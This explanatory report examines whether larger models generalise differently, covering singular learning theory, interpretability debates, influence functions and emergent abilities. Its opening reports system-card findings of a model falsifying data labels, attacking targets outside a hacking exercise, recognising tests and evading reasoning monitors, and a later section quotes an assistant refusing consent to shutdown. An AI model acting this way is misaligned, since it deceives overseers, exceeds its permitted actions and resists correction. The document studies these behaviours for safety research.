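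OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo Research, a safety lab that examined the reasoning GPT-6 Astra wrote out while it worked. This reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because evaluation awareness was so common and the testing period so short.

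Evaluation awareness can also make bad behaviour hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks such targets only when it has correctly concluded that they aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network. The institute doesn't yet know how much these thoughts influence the model's actions.

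These figures compare successive products, which differ in training and perhaps in size, so they don't show that size causes evaluation awareness. They also count only awareness that a model puts into words. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the highlights Mowshowitz reproduces, GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. After the GPT-6 Astra results, OpenAI called for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning, and it is investigating monitors that use activations.

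Many interpretability researchers want such methods for the same reason. In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the goal to a brain scan. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but worried that models would become very powerful before the methods were ready. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also expect knowledge of a model's mechanisms to give more assurance about its behaviour. Their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), mainly lists the problems that the field must solve first.

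### When training prefers the less accurate rule

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the most developed argument that studying a model's behaviour is not enough. They argue that training may settle on the wrong rule because it is simpler, even when the data single out the right one. Their argument uses Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which measures a solution's complexity by its learning coefficient, $\lambda$.

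Suppose a network has reached a solution, meaning parameters whose loss is the lowest in their neighbourhood. Some nearby parameter settings have almost the same loss. If we accept only those whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest, they fill a certain volume, and as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. A simple solution has a low $\lambda$, so its volume shrinks slowly. Three examples with two parameters show how this works:

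| Excess loss near the solution | Acceptable settings | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | a disc of radius $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | a strip of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | a strip of width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

In an ordinary statistical model, where every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many changes to the parameters barely affect the function. Curvature alone can miss some of the complexity. For example, the loss $w_1^4$ has no curvature at its minimum, so Wilson's effective dimensionality would be zero there, although $w_1$ still affects the loss.

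The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which doesn't pick a single network but gives every parameter setting a probability. After $n$ examples, this probability is proportional to the setting's prior probability times $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum therefore count for little. The remaining ones fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and each has a weight of about $e^{-n\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss at the solution. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives a score for the whole region around the solution:

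$$\text{score} \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n.$$

The region with the lowest score has the highest probability. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows only logarithmically. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore be more probable than a more accurate one.

For example, suppose an accurate solution has a learning coefficient of 100, and a simpler one has a coefficient of 50 but a loss that is 0.01 nats higher. The simpler solution is more probable as long as $0.01\,n < 50 \log n$:

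| Examples $n$ | Penalty for higher loss, $0.01\,n$ | Advantage in complexity, $50\log n$ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | simpler |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | simpler |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | more accurate |

The preference changes abruptly at about 55,000 examples. By this formula, the simpler solution is about 90 times as probable as the accurate one 500 examples before the change, and the odds are reversed 500 examples after it. The exact position of the change is less certain, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If these terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the change would move by about 1,100 examples.

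A loss difference of 0.01 could arise if the simple rule did one nat worse on one example in a hundred. If it did so on only one in a thousand, the accurate solution would not become the more probable one until about 670,000 examples. If the two rules never disagreed on the training data, the simpler one would remain more probable however much data there was. This could happen with the two mango rules if "good if brown" were slightly simpler for the network to represent than "good if soft".

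Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to AI alignment. Developers train models on examples of good behaviour, human preferences or long written specifications, and following these may require many exceptions and fine distinctions. A heuristic that handles most cases correctly could have a much lower learning coefficient than the intended behaviour, so training might settle on it. They add that compressing a model for use on phones or robots, which gives up some accuracy for lower complexity, could make this worse. Nobody has measured the coefficients of an aligned solution and its shortcut in a large model, so the calculation shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is likely.

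### Measuring the learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues developed the usual way of estimating the learning coefficient. Starting from the trained network, they take many small steps that combine the ordinary training gradient with random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They record the loss along the way and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\bigl(\text{average loss during sampling} - \text{loss of the trained network}\bigr).$$

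The sampler visits parameter settings with excess loss $\varepsilon$ in proportion to their volume times $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where $k = n/\log n$. If the volume grows as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the average excess loss is $\lambda/k$, and multiplying it by $k$ gives $\lambda$. With 50,000 examples, the average excess loss would be about 0.011 for a solution with $\lambda = 50$ and about 0.022 for one with $\lambda = 100$. The result depends on the step size and the strength of the pull, so it is safer to compare networks sampled in the same way than to rely on absolute values. Comparing networks of different sizes is harder, because the same step size and pull may not suit all of them.

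Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. But they point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which the two behaved similarly. A transformer received a few input-output pairs produced by a linear rule and had to predict the next output. It could learn a general method that works for any linear rule, or memorise the particular rules in its training data. In training, it first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and then moved to the memorising one, as a Bayesian learner would when given more and more examples. Here the simple solution generalised to new rules, whereas in the alignment argument the simple solution is the shortcut, so the solution the theory predicts will be preferred need not be the one people want.

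It also doesn't cover how the learning coefficient changes with model size. For Bayesian predictions, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best attainable loss by about $\lambda/n$. A network with a million parameters and a coefficient of 100 would therefore generalise as well as an ordinary statistical model with 200 parameters. If larger networks reached solutions with lower coefficients on the same data, this would be a precise form of Hubinger's claim that they learn simpler solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that extra capacity may let models converge on simpler structure, which could make larger models easier to interpret. They mention double descent as a parallel, but it provides mixed evidence for simpler solutions.

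Even a perfect estimate of the coefficient would be a single number, and we could not tell from it whether a network judges mangoes by colour or softness. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want to connect the theory to interpretability. They also want to know which patterns in the data produce which structures in the model, so that developers could choose training data with a predictable effect.

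### A mechanics of learning

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far. Tinkerers built the early engines, but as pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The comparison gives some reason to want a theory, but not necessarily one that describes individual circuits. Thermodynamics deals with quantities such as pressure and temperature, and engineers can use it without tracking individual molecules.

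In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory of roughly this kind, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network's parameters move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every parameter, activation and gradient. The theory would predict aggregate quantities and typical behaviour, whereas the compression bounds discussed earlier give worst-case guarantees.

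Parts of such a theory already make correct predictions. Saxe and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. In the simplest case, if a pattern has strength $s$ in the data and the network has so far learned it with strength $a$, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

with time measured in suitable units. Learning starts slowly because $a$ is small, then speeds up and levels off at $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and a pattern of strength 0.5 at time 6.2. The network therefore learns strong patterns first, each in a fairly sudden step, although the training process never changes.

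Another regularity concerns the step size of gradient descent. On a parabola with curvature $c$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta c$, so the steps diverge if $c$ exceeds $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. In neural networks trained on all their data at once, the largest curvature often rises to about this limit and then stays there without training diverging, a behaviour called the edge of stability. The step size therefore helps determine how flat the final solution is.

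Simon and colleagues also point to theories of how training settings should change with width, which let developers tune the step size on a small network and convert it for a larger one. With a common optimiser, for example, the step size for the hidden layers should fall in inverse proportion to width, so a network 16 times wider needs a step size one sixteenth as large. This is one of the clearest practical successes of theory, and it concerns size directly, but developers can use it only to decide how to train a large model, not to predict what the model will learn.

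Simon and colleagues also count scaling laws as evidence, putting them in the same category as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler found his laws in astronomical data decades before Newton derived them from a theory of gravity. Scaling laws, too, have been found in data but largely not yet derived from theory, and Simon and colleagues list predicting them among the open problems. Learning mechanics therefore doesn't yet explain the main fact about model size, which is that loss falls smoothly as models grow.

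Simon and colleagues see interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. They expect the two to support each other, and hope that a theory of training will put interpretability on firmer foundations. For example, interpretability researchers could use a theory of how training allocates directions to features to decide what to look for. In return, they could check whether real networks contain the predicted features, as Huang and colleagues did when they looked for the order of the 100 tokens. The two camps also overlap. Eric Michaud, who proposed with colleagues that models learn skills as discrete quanta, co-wrote both Simon and colleagues' paper and Sharkey and colleagues' review.

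A theory of typical behaviour leaves a gap for safety. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and someone trying to make a model misbehave will look for such cases.

### The case for measuring from outside

Researchers found most of the known effects of size, including double descent and scaling laws, by measuring accuracy or loss, without examining what a network represents. These measurements work the same way for models of every size. Internal features are harder to compare fairly, because larger models have more layers and dimensions in which to find them.

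Outward tests can also distinguish between rules if researchers choose inputs on which the rules disagree, such as mangoes that stay green when ripe. Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers this way in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks tended to answer "elephant".

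Researchers who train their own models can control the training data as well as the tests. They can change how often a task occurs, or remove the examples that would distinguish two rules, and measure the effect on behaviour. Such experiments are affordable mainly with small models, so their value depends on how well the results predict the behaviour of large ones.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that machine learning has reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how a model's structure affects generalisation. They also find it surprising how well fine-tuning turns text predictors into assistants. They object, though, that later training can easily undo safety training, which suggests to them that safety training changes the model only superficially. But this evidence also came from training models further and testing them, so experiments that don't look inside a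 model can reveal a weakness that ordinary test scores would miss.

Outward tests are limited mainly because someone has to think of the relevant difference first. Geirhos and colleagues could build their pictures because they already suspected that texture mattered. If a model uses a rule nobody has thought of, no one will know which inputs to try. A sparse autoencoder might suggest a candidate rule, and outward tests could then check whether it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs.

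### Can anyone understand a whole model?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of trying to reverse-engineer neural networks had produced little of practical use. They attributed this to the nature of neural networks, which they said resemble the weather or a living organism in that people can often predict their behaviour from large-scale patterns but not by tracing every part. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended starting from patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts, and using them to monitor and steer a model.

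The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that we can understand everything in a large model. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 32 gigabytes, as much as the plain text of tens of thousands of novels. If it uses much of that capacity for facts and exceptions that don't follow from one another, no short explanation can cover them all.

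However, a single behaviour can have a short explanation. For Huang and colleagues' comparison task, that explanation is the order of the 100 tokens. To explain why a larger model learned this task when a smaller one didn't, we need to account only for that order and how the model learned it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore weaker against explaining particular effects of size than against the most ambitious form of interpretability. Their own proposal also involves looking inside models, but in less detail.

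### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers have divided over a similar issue. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on developing very capable AI safely, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

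Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Nanda no longer expects researchers to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees about them. "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out," Nanda said, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. But Nanda thinks partial understanding has already produced results useful for safety, and expects it to produce more.

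Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that understanding mechanisms helps most when behaviour can't distinguish two hypotheses, such as that a model is honest or that it only appears to be. Gao also expected well-founded methods to transfer better to future models, and saw progress in circuits that were becoming simpler and easier to verify. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected practical effect, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them.

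*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that treat the model as a black box, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it has helped anyone understand the model. That risk is real, but researchers doing ambitious work face the opposite one. Without an outside measure of success, they can mistake a readable story about a feature for a correct explanation.

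For questions about model size, researchers could design a proxy task that requires understanding. One group would examine the internals of a small and a large model trained on the same data and, from those alone, predict on which new inputs the two models will disagree. A second group would make the same prediction from only the models' test results. The researchers would then run both models and compare the two groups' accuracy. If the first group did better, interpretability would have added something that the test results did not provide. Without such a task, a pragmatic programme could build excellent safety monitors and still not explain the effect of size.

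### Four questions of fact

Which of these approaches best explains the effect of size depends partly on whether size changes what a model learns from the same data. If larger models learn the same things as smaller ones, only faster and more accurately, loss curves describe most of the effect. If they learn different rules or rely on different examples, researchers need a way to identify those rules or examples.

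Small-scale experiments are useful for explaining large models only if their results carry over. If they do, researchers can repeat an experiment many times on small models, change one thing at a time, and use the large model only for a final check. Abilities that appear only in large models would limit this approach. So would behaviour such as recognising when a test is under way, if it depends on size.

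Proponents of interpretability also need to show that it has explained at least one effect of size, meaning a difference between models of different sizes. Finding readable features in a large model isn't enough. The methods must also keep working as models grow. A method that explains a small network completely but only a shrinking part of larger ones would be least informative about the models whose generalisation people most want to understand.

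## Whether larger models draw on their training data differently

Suppose a small model and a large one complete a sentence equally well. The small one may have learned the completion from passages that contain the same words, and the large one from passages that make the same point in other words. The large model would then probably cope better with a paraphrase. To find out whether size makes this kind of difference, researchers try to identify the training examples responsible for an output.

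### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for every passage in a large text collection would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, avoid retraining by estimating how the output would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

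Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples. We now give an example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ is the same as adding a copy of $z$ to the training data. At the new minimum, the gradient of the whole expression must be zero. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$ to the gradient, and a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ adds about $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the average loss curves in every direction. These must cancel, so $\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. If $f$ is the output we care about, such as the log-probability of an answer, its change per unit of extra weight is

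$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } f = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

An example is influential if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that affects the output. The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data curves in each direction, so the same gradient moves the parameters only a hundredth as far in a direction with 100 times the curvature.

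For instance, suppose a model predicts the same weight for every mango. Trained with squared error on 100 mangoes, it learns their average, 300 grams. If we add a mango of 401 grams, the formula predicts that the average will rise by 1.01 grams, and retraining raises it by exactly 1 gram.

### Approximations for large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) applied the formula to four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model's Hessian would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, so they had to simplify it. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position in the text separately and hold most of the parameters, and treated these layers as independent of each other.

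Within each layer, they approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, which builds it from one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has $1.6\times10^{13}$ entries, while EK-FAC needs about 21 million numbers.

Another problem is that training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With these changes, the calculation instead estimates what would happen if the finished model learned a little more from one example, while penalties kept its parameters and its other outputs close to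 their current values.

Calculating gradients for the whole training set would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched a sample of at least 10 million passages, each 512 tokens long, and used each passage's gradient for many queries at once.

### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to continue existing. For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short word sequences with this exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another argued that a government without a majority had no right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two passages shared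 few words with the query but were about wanting to survive. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

Other queries gave similar results:

| Query | Influential passage for 810 million parameters | Influence | Influential passage for 52 billion parameters | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
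| Assistant rejects a trade-off between harm and helpfulness as a "race to the bottom" | Comment on parody that uses the same phrase | 0.681 | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
| Word problem about selling clips | Court case about clips on a lift | 0.411 | Worked calculation of average numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| Search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | The same algorithm in another programming language | 0.015 |
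| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Textbook passage that contains the fact | 0.122 | Study notes that contain the fact | 0.055 |

An influence of 1 means adding a copy of the passage would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues chose the passages in the table as illustrations and did not always pick the top-ranked one. The lower influences in the large model could mean that its answers depend on more passages, or that it already gives those answers a high probability, which leaves less room for another example to raise it.

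As the last row suggests, size doesn't always change the kind of passage that matters. At every size, the top passages for simple facts often contained the answer, and those for famous quotations were near-identical copies. *Under the Influence* (2026), which applied influence functions to small models, draws a similar distinction in grammar. For sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "herself", the larger models drew on more kinds of related structure. The paper predicts less change for constructions that follow a fixed pattern, such as "there is".

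The clearest evidence that larger models generalise more abstractly comes from translated queries. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for one about the composition of water, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually with model size, which shared English words can't explain.

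Word order remained a limitation at every size. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how strongly differently worded training sentences influenced a model's ability to complete it with the name. Paraphrases had a strong influence as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Order had a similar effect on translation. In one example with the largest model, a passage of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing each pair reduced this to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

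### Facts and procedures at two sizes

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare how models answer factual questions and solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 questions of each kind.

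A document that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question often influenced its answers to others that required the same procedure with different numbers. Factual questions rarely shared influential documents in this way. The answer to a factual question appeared among its 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Many answers to the reasoning steps occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents, so their absence from the top 500 suggests that the models weren't simply retrieving them.

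The fall from 55% to 30% is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the larger model got harder questions. Ruis and colleagues chose factual questions so that each model would get half of them right, which meant asking the larger one about more obscure facts, such as the year a particular library opened. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports the opposite trend. As models grew in both parameters and training tokens, their influential examples were more likely to state the fact in question, although many strongly influential ones still didn't.

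The fairest comparison of the two Command R models uses 20 questions about the slope of a line, which were the same for both. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. The smaller model's lists contained 18 different documents of this kind, which appeared 38 times in total, while the larger model's contained only 8, which appeared 51 times. Each document therefore appeared for about two questions on average in the smaller model and six in the larger. This is what one would expect if the larger model had learned a more general procedure, but the evidence comes from one task and one pair of models.

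### Small and large models respond alike to a change of data

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, directly measured how changing the training data affects models of different sizes. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data sets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four from methods that automatically select useful text. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the training sets that gave a small model low loss also gave the largest model low loss.

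The losses of small models usually rose and fell with those of larger ones. Losses for models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much computation. The correlation was consistently high on four of the six test sets. It was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets, especially for the smallest models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. On some tests, the losses of small models tracked those of the largest model even when the small models did no better than random guessing.

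Each correlation uses only ten data sets. With ten independent points, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value between about 0.62 and 0.98.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested the influence of individual examples, in image classifiers. They scored each training image by its estimated effect and used the scores to predict a large network's losses after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with scores from the large network itself and 0.19 with scores from a network 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful and most harmful images also overlapped considerably across sizes. These results conflict more directly with the idea that size changes which examples matter. But correlations of about 0.2 are low, so the scores miss much of what determines the losses, and size could affect the part they miss.

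*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found similarities between sizes. In Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, hard-to-predict text had a larger share of the influence in the middle of training than at the beginning or end. Some transitions came later in smaller models, which may mean they go through the same phases more slowly.

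### How both findings can hold

Khaddaj and colleagues compared the effects of whole data sets on average loss, while Grosse and colleagues looked for the individual passages that influenced particular answers. Two models can respond in the same way to a change of data set for different reasons. Suppose that removing science fiction from the training data raises the loss on the shutdown answer by 0.10 in a small model and 0.20 in a large one, removing news raises it by 0.02 and 0.04, and removing computer code has no effect on either. The changes in loss are perfectly correlated between the two models, but the small model may have learned phrases like "continue existing" from the science fiction, while the large one may have drawn on its stories about machines that don't want to die.

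The studies of language models also cover different model sizes. The largest model Khaddaj and colleagues studied has 760 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied. A change in the kind of generalisation that happens mostly above a billion parameters would therefore appear only in the study by Grosse and colleagues.

Even exact measurements of influence can disagree if they define influence differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a clothing-image classifier simple enough for accurate calculations. They ranked training examples by the effect of one additional training step on each, then by the effect of giving each slightly more weight and finding the new optimum. The two rankings were almost unrelated. This can help reconcile studies that use different measures, but it doesn't explain why Grosse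 and colleagues found shared words in small models and shared themes in large ones, because Grosse and colleagues used the same measure at every size.

### How far to trust the estimates

The formula describes small changes around the final parameters, but a model may have learned something through a large reorganisation much earlier. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits, for example. This matters for comparisons between sizes because, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, only larger models made the delayed jump from memorising sums to working them out. The examples that caused such a jump may have little influence on the finished model.

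The loss function could also distort the comparison. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of $1-p$. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore produces a very small gradient, even if the model learned the relevant fact from it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient lacks this factor.

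They tested the change on models that had learned invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With the usual loss, EK-FAC found 70% of the correct documents when there was one per fact, but only 45% when there were fifty. Using the new loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents that several methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

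Large models predict more tokens confidently than small ones, so passages that repeat a query's words could lose influence as models grow, even if they were just as important during training. This might explain part of the shift from words to themes, but not all of it. Copies of famous quotations still ranked first in the 52-billion-parameter model, and greater confidence in English passages wouldn't make them more influential on Korean queries. Repeating the comparison using Yu and colleagues' loss would show how much of the shift remains.

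Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. They make many small random changes to the trained parameters, using the same kind of sampling that estimates the learning coefficient, and record the losses on a training example and on a query. The influence of the example on the query's loss is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{loss on the example},\ \text{loss on the query}).$$

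If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the query. In retraining experiments with small image classifiers, this method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse in a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The method captures more of the shape of the loss than the classical formula does, but still only near the final parameters.

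A more serious problem is that influence scores don't always predict the effect of changing examples' weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should have encouraged this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should have discouraged it most, then retrained the models with these examples either deleted or given double weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often little better than those of changing random examples.

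Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better, and better than rewriting random ones. The scores therefore identified examples relevant to the behaviour but did not reliably predict the effect of changing the weights, which the formula is supposed to estimate. By contrast, Ruis and colleagues reported that removing influential fine-tuning examples reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

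Redundancy may explain some of the failures. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the most influential examples tend to resemble each other, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their individual effects. If a hundred passages teach the same thing, deleting ten of them may have no effect on the model.

The shift from words to themes is therefore good evidence that related passages affect large and small trained models differently, but weaker evidence that a large model learned its answer from the thematic passages and would have answered differently without them.

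### A retraining experiment

Researchers could test this by removing whole groups of passages and retraining models of two sizes. For a set of queries, they would collect one group of passages that share words with the queries but not their theme, and another that share the theme but few of the words. They would then train a model of each size on the full data, on the data with each group removed in turn, and on the data without a random group of the same length. Each group should be large enough that removing it has a measurable effect, and should include near-duplicates so that the remaining data can't easily replace it.

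Suppose that removing the word group lowers the small model's log-probability for the correct answers by 0.4, and removing the theme group lowers it by 0.1. If the same removals lower the large model's log-probability by 0.1 and 0.4, the two models learned the answers from different kinds of text. If they lower it by 0.2 and 0.05, the large model depends less on both groups but in the same proportion.

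*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes 270 training runs of a model with 67 million parameters, each leaving out a group of sentences, to check influence estimates for grammar. Doing the same with much larger models was beyond that project's budget, but the experiment here would need only 20 runs per model size, with five random seeds for each of the four data sets. At 140 billion tokens per run, the 40 runs for models with 800 million and 7 billion parameters would take a little over a fifth of the computation needed to train one compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters.

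A clear difference between these two sizes would answer the question for the chosen queries. Finding no clear difference would be less conclusive, because Grosse and colleagues found the strongest thematic influences at 52 billion parameters.

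## Whether the behaviour of large models can be predicted from small ones

The proposed retraining experiment could miss a change that happens only in larger models, as could any study that uses small models to understand large ones. If large models mostly behave as outside measurements of small ones suggest, there is less need to examine their internals. If they often don't, researchers have to repeat their measurements at full size, which few can afford, or look inside small models for signs that outside measurements miss.

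### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays at chance level until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance, so the rise can't be predicted from the small models' scores. Scale here means training computation or parameter count. The two grew together in most of the model families they examined, so the thresholds don't isolate the effect of model size.

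One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without either of the changes they had proposed.

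The thresholds depend on more than the task. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could let a smaller model acquire the same ability. Thresholds also vary between model families, and the one for arithmetic differs considerably between GPT-3 and LaMDA.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token of the correct answer is $L$, so that it gets each token right with probability $p = e^{-L}$. If an answer has $k$ tokens, the errors are independent and the answer counts only when every token is right, then

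$$\text{accuracy} = p^k = e^{-kL}.$$

The loss can fall smoothly as models grow while the accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up. The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps that must all succeed. For ten steps, it gives these values:

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
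| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

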